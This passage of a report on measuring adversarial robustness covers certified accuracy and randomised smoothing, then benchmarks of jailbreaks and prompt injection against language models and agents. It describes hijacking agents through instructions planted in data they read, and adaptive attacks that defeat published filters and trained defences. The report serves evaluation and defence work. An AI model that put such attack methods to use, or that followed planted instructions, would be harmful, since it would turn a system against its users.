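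| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard model's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide model's, but this does not show that it is more robust. The wide model has more than twice as many unfinished images, and its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. Certified accuracy depends on how easy a model is to verify as well as how robust it is. The unfinished images alone took about 35 days of computing time across the six models.

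Certified models are also much less accurate. At 8/255, the leading RobustBench model of 2021 was 66.56% accurate under attack, while the best certified model in the table is only 57.19% accurate even without an attack. The RobustBench model suits a buyer who wants the model that is probably more accurate under attack, but a buyer who needs a guaranteed minimum would have to choose the certified model, which guarantees 35.49%, because the RobustBench model has no guarantee.

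### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network's interior, so it can be used on networks too large for a verifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change by an attacker has limited influence on the vote because the noise hides most of it.

Cohen and colleagues showed how to turn the vote into a guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). No change with an L2 distance below R can alter the winning label, where

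R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal distribution. p_A is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. Evaluators often assume the worst case for the runner-up, p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

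The simplified formula has a geometric explanation. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The shift does the most harm if the original classifier's answers change at a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. The probability of the winning label then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability reaches one half when d = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), at which point the label can lose its majority.

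Suppose σ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 9,400 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "stop sign". The observed share is 94%, but the evaluator needs a lower bound on the true probability, which is about 93.2% at 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.932) is about 1.49, so R = 0.25 × 1.49 ≈ 0.37.

For a 32×32 colour image, an L2 distance of 0.37 corresponds to changing every value by about 1.7/255. The certificate therefore does not cover an L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows L2 distances of up to 1.74. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same label, the lower bound on the probability would be about 99.93% and the radius only 0.80. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

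The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a supplier who certifies that version but installs the original model to save time has no guarantee for the installed system. Taking the vote among fewer copies also weakens the protection. In the example, an attacker who shifts the image by 0.36 could reduce the probability of "stop sign" to about 52%, and a vote among only 100 copies could then be wrong about a third of the time.

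The stated chance of error applies to each image, so at 0.1%, a test with 10,000 certificates could be expected to contain up to ten false ones. A report on smoothing should give σ, the confidence level, the L2 radius, and the number of copies used in the test and in the installed system.

### Estimates of the probability of failure

A statistical estimate instead measures how likely a random change within the budget is to make the model fail. If n random changes cause no failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion tests with no failures.

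In 2019, Webb and colleagues proposed a more efficient method called multi-level splitting. The evaluator starts with random changes, keeps those that bring the model closest to an error, generates new changes around them and repeats the selection. If a tenth of the changes pass each round and errors appear after nine rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

Even an accurate estimate of how often random shifts cause failure is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve by searching. In the earlier example of a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values, random shifts typically moved the sum by about 0.02 and chosen shifts moved it by 7. Suppose that the model fails if the sum falls by 0.2. A random shift must then lower the sum by nine standard deviations to cause a failure, which has a probability of roughly one in 10¹⁹, but an attacker can cause a failure with a thirty-fifth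 of the budget.

The estimate is still useful for noise and faults, where nobody chooses the worst direction. It is also partly informative about attacks. A probability above zero proves that adversarial examples exist within the budget, but a very low probability does not show that the model would resist an attacker who searches for them.

### A Lipschitz constant as a reason to stop testing

Testers also need a rule for when to stop. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (technical report TR 104 066, 2024) finds that measuring how many neurons the tests have activated is insufficient when developers alternate between testing a network and retraining it on the adversarial examples. It proposes measuring robustness instead, with a goal that the tester sets before testing.

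One of these is the global Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

distance between outputs ≤ K × distance between inputs

holds for every pair of inputs. A small K means that small changes to the input have only small effects. The tester would retrain the network until K fell below the goal.

Calculating K exactly is often infeasible, but the weights give an upper limit. For L∞ changes, the limit for one layer is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into a neuron, and multiplying the limits of all layers gives the limit for the network. In the small network above, both layers have a limit of 2, so K is at most 4. The score for the input (0.6, 0.4) is 0.35, and no change below 0.35 / 4 = 0.0875 can bring it to zero. The smallest change that does so is 0.175, so the guarantee covers half the true distance. In deep networks, this product can be too large to be useful.

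ETSI states that a network "could be considered" more robust the smaller its constant K is. This holds only if the scores stay on the same scale. Dividing all the numbers in the formula for s by ten reduces the limit on K from 4 to 0.4, but the network gives the same answers, so a tester could meet the goal without making the network more robust. The goal should therefore be set for the score divided by K, which stays at 0.0875.

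The report also includes the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted label. The report describes the score as a lower bound, but the method extrapolates from samples, so the bound is not guaranteed.

### Reporting certified and attacked accuracy together

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack if both are measured on the same model and images at the same perturbation budget. Suppose a classifier has a clean accuracy of 70% on 1,000 images and, at an L∞ budget of 2/255, a certified accuracy of 38% and an accuracy under attack of 51%. Its true robust accuracy on those images at that budget is then between 38% and 51%.

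| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Proved robust | 380 |
| Correct under every attack, but no proof | 130 |
| Broken by an attack | 190 |
| Wrong without an attack | 300 |

Robust accuracy on these images is at least 38% and at most 51%. The 13-point gap comes from the 130 images that were neither verified as robust nor successfully attacked. Reporting the midpoint of 44.5% would be a mistake, because there is no evidence that half of those 130 are robust. The evaluator should report both bounds and the four counts, together with the attacks, the verifier and its time limit. Giving the verifier more time may raise the lower bound, and a stronger attack may reduce the upper one.

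The range between the two bounds matters most when a threshold lies inside it. Under the drop rule in ISO's draft, a provider that set a threshold of 25 points and ran only the attacks would report a drop of 19 points and pass. The true drop could be anywhere from 19 to 32 points, so the model may or may not meet the threshold. The model would meet a required robust accuracy of 35% on these images whatever attack anyone invents later.

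Sampling error widens the range for images outside the test set. With 1,000 test images, a 95% margin of about three percentage points at each end extends the range from 38–51% to roughly 35–54%.

The evaluator should also compare the results image by image, because the two percentages alone would not reveal a conflict. If an attack succeeds on an image that the verifier has proved robust, either the verifier is wrong or the two tests differed in some condition, such as the perturbation budget, image preprocessing or numerical precision. For randomised smoothing, the attack has to stay within the certified L2 radius and target the smoothed classifier, because the original model is a different system.

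## Reporting attacks on language models and agents

Robust accuracy requires a correct label for every input, a limit on how far an attacker may change the input, and an easy way to check the answer. Tests of large language models usually have none of these, so evaluators instead report how often an attack makes the model do something it should not. This figure depends on what they count as a success, how many attempts they allow and who judges the responses.

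### Why classifier figures do not carry over

A refusal, a warning or a general remark may all be acceptable responses when someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime. The chatbot may also begin with a refusal and then give usable instructions. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, point out that attack studies define success differently. Some count any response without an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require a response that achieves the harmful purpose. Suppose that in 100 trials an attack produces 60 responses without an explicit refusal, and that 35 of those attempt an answer and 12 contain usable instructions. The success rate is 60%, 35% or 12%, depending on the definition.

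Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts, the texts that users give a model. An attacker can replace every word of a request without changing its purpose, so a limit on changed words would exclude many realistic attacks. The threat model has to set other limits, such as which text the attacker controls, how many attempts they get and what they see after each one. The nearest equivalent to a graph of accuracy against budget is a graph of success rate against the number of attempts.

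Clean accuracy has no direct counterpart in a test of harmful requests, because the unaltered input is already a request that the model should refuse. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score with and without an attack, much as a classifier that labels every image "cat" has an accuracy drop of zero. Maple and colleagues therefore advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores. Results on harmless requests would show whether the model has become safer or merely less useful.

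### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt to get a response the developer has tried to prevent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use "prompt injection" for attacks in which a third party tries to turn the system against its user. The usual target is an agent, a language model that can use tools such as email and a web browser. The third party places instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads while working for the user.

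Other definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) quotes a draft update of ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology. The draft defines prompt injection as any instruction in the input that gets around a system's restrictions, and jailbreaking as the case in which the user supplies that instruction. A supplier using these definitions may include jailbreaks in its rate for "prompt injection". The threat model in a report should state who wrote the attack text and how it reached the system.

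Success is often easier to check for agents than for chatbots. If the attacker wants the agent to send a file to a stranger, the evaluator can check whether the agent sent it. But the evaluator still has to decide how far an attack must get to count as a success. WASP, a benchmark for web agents described by Maple and colleagues, measures separately whether an attack diverts the agent from the user's task and whether the agent completes the attacker's goal. If the agent starts the attacker's task but fails to complete it, the attack succeeds only by the first measure.

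### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a counterpart to the accuracy drop. It starts from AILuminate, a benchmark of how often models respond unsafely to harmful requests, and repeats the test with the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. The difference is

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

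The latest version is 1.0, from October 2026. It uses 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. The evaluators submit each request to the model directly, then rewrite it with known jailbreak techniques and submit each new version as a single message in a new conversation. An automatic judge built from language models scores every response from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures how much practical help it gives. A response counts as unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale, but for privacy and sexual content only the score for practical help is used.

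| | Version 0.5 (October 2025) | Version 1.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Text models tested | 39 | 8 |
| Original requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Safe responses without attack | 79.89% | 88.92% |
| Safe responses under attack | 60.07% | 81.35% |
| Resilience Gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between versions, so the smaller gap in version 1.0 is not evidence that models have become safer. The choice of models alone could account for much of the difference. In version 1.0, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. This comparison by size is also uncertain, because the evaluators chose their attack settings by trying them on three models, one of which was among the three smaller models in the test. That model's gap may therefore be too large.

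Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. This cannot happen with robust accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged, whereas the jailbreak benchmark counts only the rewritten requests. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten text, or the judge may have misread the responses, and Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell which. A buyer should not treat a negative gap as extra protection, since an attacker would use the plain request instead.

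The benchmark also averages over attacks, which understates what an attacker who picks the best technique could do. Attacks based on role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for a structured output format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for several other categories were only 12.0% to 14.9%. Without an attack, the rate was 11.08%, so role-play and templates raised it by about 24.6 points, more than three times the published gap. Goel and colleagues noticed that weak techniques also diluted the influence of a few strong ones in version 0.5. Counting a request as broken if any technique succeeds would give a higher rate still.

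Results for single categories depend on few responses. Violent crime had the largest gap, with unsafe responses rising from 1.56% to 16.67% under attack. With 24 requests and eight models, the first figure is three unsafe responses out of 192, and one more would have raised it by about half a percentage point. The rates also don't describe harmful requests in general, because MLCommons first kept requests that had produced unsafe responses from at least two of 12 models, then favoured those that most models had answered safely. This selection makes the effect of an attack easier to see.

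The evaluators publish the scoring rules but withhold the attacks, so that developers cannot train their models against them. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test, although authorised auditors can examine the records. A supplier who cites a Resilience Gap should give the benchmark version and both safe-response rates, because the same result could otherwise be reported as "7.57 points" or as "68% more unsafe responses".

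### Errors by automatic judges

People cannot read tens of thousands of responses for every test, so evaluators usually use another language model to classify them as safe or unsafe. Maple and colleagues checked their judge against 859 responses that people had labelled. It labelled 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. For the judge in version 0.5, these rates were 17.1% and 29.7%.

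MLCommons accepted many false alarms to miss fewer unsafe responses. One judge that Goel and colleagues rejected flagged only 1.3% of safe responses but missed 84.8% of unsafe ones. It would have made almost any model look robust. Readers may not notice such a problem if a report gives only one of the two error rates.

Let t be the true share of unsafe responses, a the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses, and b the share of safe responses that it flags. The judge then reports an unsafe share of

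m = t × (1 − a) + (1 − t) × b

Solving this for t does not give a valid correction to the published results, because the error rates from the labelled responses cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. With a = 0.164 and b = 0.379, m would be at least 37.9% even if every response were safe, but the reported values were 11.08% and 18.65%. Solving for t under attack gives about −42%, which is impossible. The labelled set probably contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The error rates are still a good reason not to treat the benchmark's unsafe rates as precise.

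Judge errors can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses 10% of the time both with and without an attack, and the judge misses 10% of those in both tests. If the judge also flags 5% of safe responses to plain requests, the measured unsafe rate is 13.5%. If the attacks lead to odd formats that make the judge flag 15% of safe responses, the measured rate is 22.5%. The apparent gap is nine points, larger than the overall gap in version 1.0, although the model behaved equally well in both tests. Maple and colleagues grade models relative to a reference model, which cancels errors that affect all models equally but not errors that vary with a model's style or the attack.

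Human labels are less certain than they look. When nine reviewers rated the same 40 responses, reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scales on which it was based. One person labelled the other 819 responses.

An automated attack that searches for high scores can exploit the judge as well as the model, by finding a response that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. If that would take too long, an evaluator can check a random sample of responses from each attack and each model, and report the judge's false positive and false negative rates separately for responses with and without an attack.

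### Success over repeated attempts

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at an attack has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A supplier could truthfully report either figure for the same model.

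Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much easier to attack than others. The table compares three invented models with the same average success rate on the first attempt.

| Attempts | Every request has a 5% chance | Half have a 10% chance, half have none | 5% always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 25 | 72% | 46% | 5% |
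| 100 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

If an attacker only repeats the same attack, differences between requests always make the success rate grow more slowly than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each refusal and changes the attack can exceed the predicted rate, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. Since these effects work in opposite directions, an evaluator has to run the repeated attempts rather than calculate the result from one. Evaluators should also report whether the attacker repeated one attack or developed new ones, and whether the operator would have blocked the account after several failures.

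### Agent hijacking

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured how new attacks and repeated attacks affected an agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, describes tests with AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent an ordinary task in a simulated office, travel, messaging or banking system and places an attacker's instructions in data the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

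The strongest of the existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three systems, so the attackers did not need detailed knowledge of the setting. A report based only on the existing attacks would have shown that the model had improved greatly against them, but would have missed its remaining weakness.

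To study repetition, CAISI chose five tasks for the attacker, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%. Some attacks must therefore have kept failing, as in the right-hand columns of the table above.

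The average also mixes outcomes of very different severity. Running a malicious program had a high success rate and could give the attacker control of the user's computer, while stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often but would still be serious. If a supplier prevented only the harmless email, the average would fall with little benefit to users. The model is two years old, so these percentages do not describe current agents, but the difference between old and new attacks still matters for how evaluators should test current agents.

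Later models also failed under determined attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. That result alone is little help in comparing the models, because each faced about 19,000 attempts on average, and a model that gives way only once in 5,000 attempts would almost certainly fail at least once. The number of successful attacks was more informative. It differed sharply between models and had no consistent link to their capability. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse, so tests of robust models are the better source of strong ready-made attacks for evaluators.

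### Defences that claimed near-zero attack success

Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated defences for language models, as Athalye and colleagues had done for image classifiers. Most of the 12 defences they tested had shown attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. Those evaluations had used fixed sets of known attacks, or general search methods not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the success rate above 90% for most of them.

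| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two; up to 98% for RPO |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%; every case tested; 96% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
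| Relies on a check that the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested; 95% |

The same benchmark's fixed attacks had a 2% success rate against MetaSecAlign. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the evaluators used a different test for each type of defence and chose the attack they expected to work best. For Data Sentinel, for instance, the attacker had to make the model perform another classification task, not give a harmful answer.

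The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. Keeping the method secret therefore gave some protection, but far less than a near-zero attack success rate would suggest.

Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated search. The first follows gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, but they consider it unreliable for text because a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. In the second, a language model proposes attacks and learns from their scores. The third keeps the best attacks found so far and uses a language model to vary them. More than 500 people took part in a contest to break the defences by hand. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of cases that both tried, and the participants together succeeded in all of them.

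The last figure is for hundreds of people combined, so a single attacker would have done worse. Even so, a failed automated attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. PGD and AutoAttack find most of the weaknesses of ordinary classifiers, but the automated search here missed nearly a third of the cases that people could break. If a supplier reports only automated attacks, experts will probably find more weaknesses.

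Like Athalye and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues do not tightly limit the attacker's computing power, and they do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. They agree, however, that filters can stop casual attackers.

### Robustness figures in system cards

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model and its test results. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. This can show progress, but it does not let a buyer compare two companies' safeguards. The following invented entries show which details are needed.

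| | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompt injections | 5% | 30% |
| Attempts allowed | 1 | Up to 10 |
| Extra safeguards, such as filters | On | Off |
| Tester | The developer, with published attacks | An outside team, with new attacks |

Card A's attack success rate is one-sixth of card B's, but the difference in the number of attempts could explain the whole gap. If B's attempts were independent, its 30% rate over ten attempts would correspond to 3.5% for one. If the same attacks succeeded every time and the others never did, the rate for one attempt would also be 30%. Without more information about the attempts, a reader can conclude only that B's average rate per attempt is between 3% and 30%. The developer could settle this by publishing the rates for one attempt and for ten.

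B's figure describes the model alone, and A's describes the product that customers use. A buyer needs the result with safeguards on, if the supplier will install the same safeguards. The result with safeguards off shows what protection remains if an attacker gets past the filter or a customer builds a product without it. Neither result can be calculated from the other. If a filter stops 90% of attacks and the model resists 90%, 1% of attacks succeed against both only if the two fail independently, and an attacker who knows about both will look for text that defeats them together.

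Who tests a model matters mainly because the tester chooses the attacks. Card A's published attacks resemble those that succeeded 11% of the time in CAISI's study, where new attacks later succeeded 81% of the time. An outside team also has less reason to want a low figure. Card B is therefore better evidence despite its higher rate, though it doesn't prove that model B is more robust.

A low attack success rate in one area may not apply to another. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from FAR.AI, reports that it took about five hours to jailbreak a model for requests about biological misuse, where developers had invested most, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A model can therefore look robust in its system card and still be publicly jailbroken soon after release.

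The AILuminate benchmark allows only one message per attempt, but a real attacker can continue after a refusal. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message and multi-message attacks on 15 models. With several messages instead of one, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 34.74 percentage points for Nova Lite. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in showing such weaknesses. Even so, shifts of this size in both directions suggest that a single-message result is a poor substitute for testing full conversations.

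Testing several companies' models under the same conditions can avoid these differences. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes such a test of four models in July. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each model, in five areas including chemical, biological and cyber threats. It counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The testers found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at roughly $58 for a working one, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at roughly $278. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

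Unlike a success rate, the cost gives a buyer an idea of how much effort an attacker needs. But the zero for the last two models counts only universal jailbreaks. An attack that succeeded on 70% of the requests would not qualify, so both models may have given harmful answers. Even for universal jailbreaks, no success in 1,000 random attacks only makes it likely that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks assembled in the same way would work. Attackers can also invent techniques that the test did not include, and FAR.AI itself calls its standard a minimum.

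### Draft guidance from industry and the ITU

Industry has begun to rate individual jailbreaks by their consequences. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has published a draft that gives each jailbreak up to three points for each of four properties. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, these are how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The draft concerns cyberattacks and measures the attacker's gain against what is already available elsewhere, so the same jailbreak may be rated lower in later years. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then. Such a rating could accompany a success rate, which counts trivial and dangerous failures equally.

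The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a draft on attacks against language models, numbered X.AA-LLM. It covers only virtual worlds and "digital twins", which are computer models of real objects or systems. ITU's *Guidelines for Preventing and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2025) listed the work as "under study" in August 2025, with a target date of January 2027. The summary recommends checking inputs, training on simulated attacks and isolating a compromised system within 50 milliseconds. It gives no method for measuring how often attacks succeed, so a supplier following the recommendations would still have to choose the attacks, the number of attempts and how to judge whether an attack succeeded.

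## Comparing figures across models and settings

Suppose one supplier reports a robust accuracy of 62% for model C and another reports 55% for model D, both on CIFAR-10. These figures do not show which model is more robust, because the suppliers used different test conditions. The table gives the details of this invented example.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Reported robust accuracy | 62% | 55% |
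| L∞ budget | 8/255 | 6/255 |
| Attack | 20-step PGD, cross-entropy loss | AutoAttack |
| Test images | 1,000, all labelled correctly without an attack | All 10,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Preprocessing | None | Enlarged from 32×32 to 224×224 before the attack |

### Which differences a reader can correct

The choice of test images is the easiest difference to correct. Model C's supplier left out the images that the model gets wrong without an attack. If the 1,000 test images are a random sample of those it gets right, C's accuracy under attack over all images is 0.90 × 62% = 55.8%. Its lead over D then shrinks from seven points to 0.8 points, which is well within C's sampling error. If the supplier had chosen the images in some other way, a reader would need both suppliers' results for each image to compare the models on the images that both tests include.

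Readers can correct for a difference in budget only if the report gives accuracy at several budgets. D's report does not, so they know only that D's robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 55%. Other models are a poor guide to how far below 55% it is. Between 6/255 and 8/255, D's accuracy would fall by about 15 points at the average rate of one model in the comparison by Risse and colleagues, and by about 9 points at the average rate of another.

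Figures from different attacks can't be reliably compared without a new test. For the model by Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack gave a figure 0.7 points below Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, but for the model by Zhang and Xu the gap was 35 points. C's 55.8% could therefore fall to about 55% or to about 21% under AutoAttack. A reader who knows that C uses ordinary adversarial training can expect a small gap, but this is a guess about the defence and can't be used to adjust C's figure.

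A difference in preprocessing also requires a new test, although the direction of its effect is sometimes clear. The attacker of model D changes the enlarged picture, which has 49 times as many values as the original. If enlarging only averages neighbouring pixels, any permitted change to the original produces a permitted change to the enlarged picture, so D's attacker has at least as much freedom as one who alters the original. D might do better under C's conditions, but nobody can calculate by how much.

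After the one possible correction, C's accuracy under attack is 55.8% and D's is 55%, but C faced a weaker attack with a larger budget. Which model is more robust remains unknown until someone runs the same test on both.

Errors from different sources can also cancel, which makes a poor test look accurate. In the instructions for their RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues attack a model on only 50 images. A simple PGD attack leaves 58.0% accuracy, close to the model's official 59.53% on the full test set. But two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduce accuracy on the same 50 images to 52.0%. So the simple attack missed at least three vulnerable images, and the sample happened to be harder than average.

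### How RobustBench makes results comparable

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for image classifiers, removes these differences by setting a standard test. Its main tables cover L∞ changes of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and up to 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has a table for L2 changes of up to 0.5, and separate tables rank models by average accuracy on corrupted images. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on developers' results. A new entry needs a public paper and the model's weights, which the developers may share privately.

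The rules exclude three kinds of defence for which Croce and colleagues know of no reliable standard test:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. The substitute gradients that work on them differ from one defence to the next.
- Models with random behaviour. Their answers vary between runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- Models that run an optimisation loop for each input. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

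Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable figures for some defences to inflated figures for all. The rule on random behaviour excludes diffusion purifiers, so their suppliers cannot cite a RobustBench rank. A purifier's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it is weak.

Because developers could tune their models specifically to resist AutoAttack, anyone may submit a lower result from another attack. The leaderboard shows both AutoAttack's figure and the lowest known figure, and ranks models by the latter. AutoAttack also prints a warning if its query-only component, Square Attack, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. This happened with the model by Xiao and colleagues. Running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one helped reduce the model's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

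These extra attacks have changed conclusions about defences near the top of the leaderboards. Developers add the MeanSparse component to a finished model to suppress small variations in its internal features. One team added a different component, a "neural ODE block", to the leading model of 2021. The table compares each modified model with the one it was built on, using figures from RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

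| Added component | Images | Original model, best known | Modified model, AutoAttack | Modified model, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases the component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but the best known figure with it is lower than the original model's. For MeanSparse, the evaluators used BPDA. For the neural ODE block, they added adversarial examples made for the original model. A fixed test without such corrections would have ranked the wrong model first for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

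Small differences in conditions remain even here. Some developers used a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. One of their models has 59.64% accuracy under attack, just ahead of a model with 59.53% at the full 8/255. If its accuracy fell at the slower of the two rates in the comparison by Risse and colleagues, the extra 0.1/255 would lower it by about 0.4 points, enough to reverse their order. Until May 2022, the maintainers also mistakenly resized and cropped corrupted ImageNet images that were already the right size, and correcting this swapped first and second place.

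### The best results and their cost

The CIFAR-10 figure for L∞ changes below is from April 2026. The other figures are from the model tables in the RobustBench software.

| Images and budget | Best entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
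| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

None of the models in the main CIFAR-10 table is newer than 2024, so a supplier should call a result "the best on RobustBench", not "the best known". The ImageNet lead is also very small. The next model has 59.56%, which is six images behind on the 5,000 test images that Croce and colleagues use in their instructions.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading CIFAR-10 model, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, on 300 million artificial images in addition to the real ones. Training used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. This would take a single high-end graphics processor about four weeks at peak speed, and real training runs well below that speed. Each update in adversarial training took nine times as much computation as one in ordinary training.

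RobustBench notes the use of extra data but does not rank models by the computation used to train them, so a higher rank may reflect more computation rather than a better method. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a smaller model with the same computation as the previous record holder. It reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, about a point higher, with less than a third of the parameters. A buyer with modest hardware might prefer it to the top-ranked model.

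More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that more computation improves robust accuracy less than it improves ordinary accuracy. They also had difficulty reproducing some of the leading methods exactly. A leaderboard entry therefore applies only to the weights that were tested, and a supplier who trains a new model with the same method has to test that model too.

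### What a leaderboard position leaves out

RobustBench gives each model's clean accuracy but does not show how much the defence lowered it. The only undefended model in the CIFAR-10 table has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, barely above the leader's 93.68%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with a wider range of undefended ones. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 99.50%, and the 98 models defended against L∞ changes are on average 12.0 points below it. The average gap is 7.6 points when the comparison is with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture.

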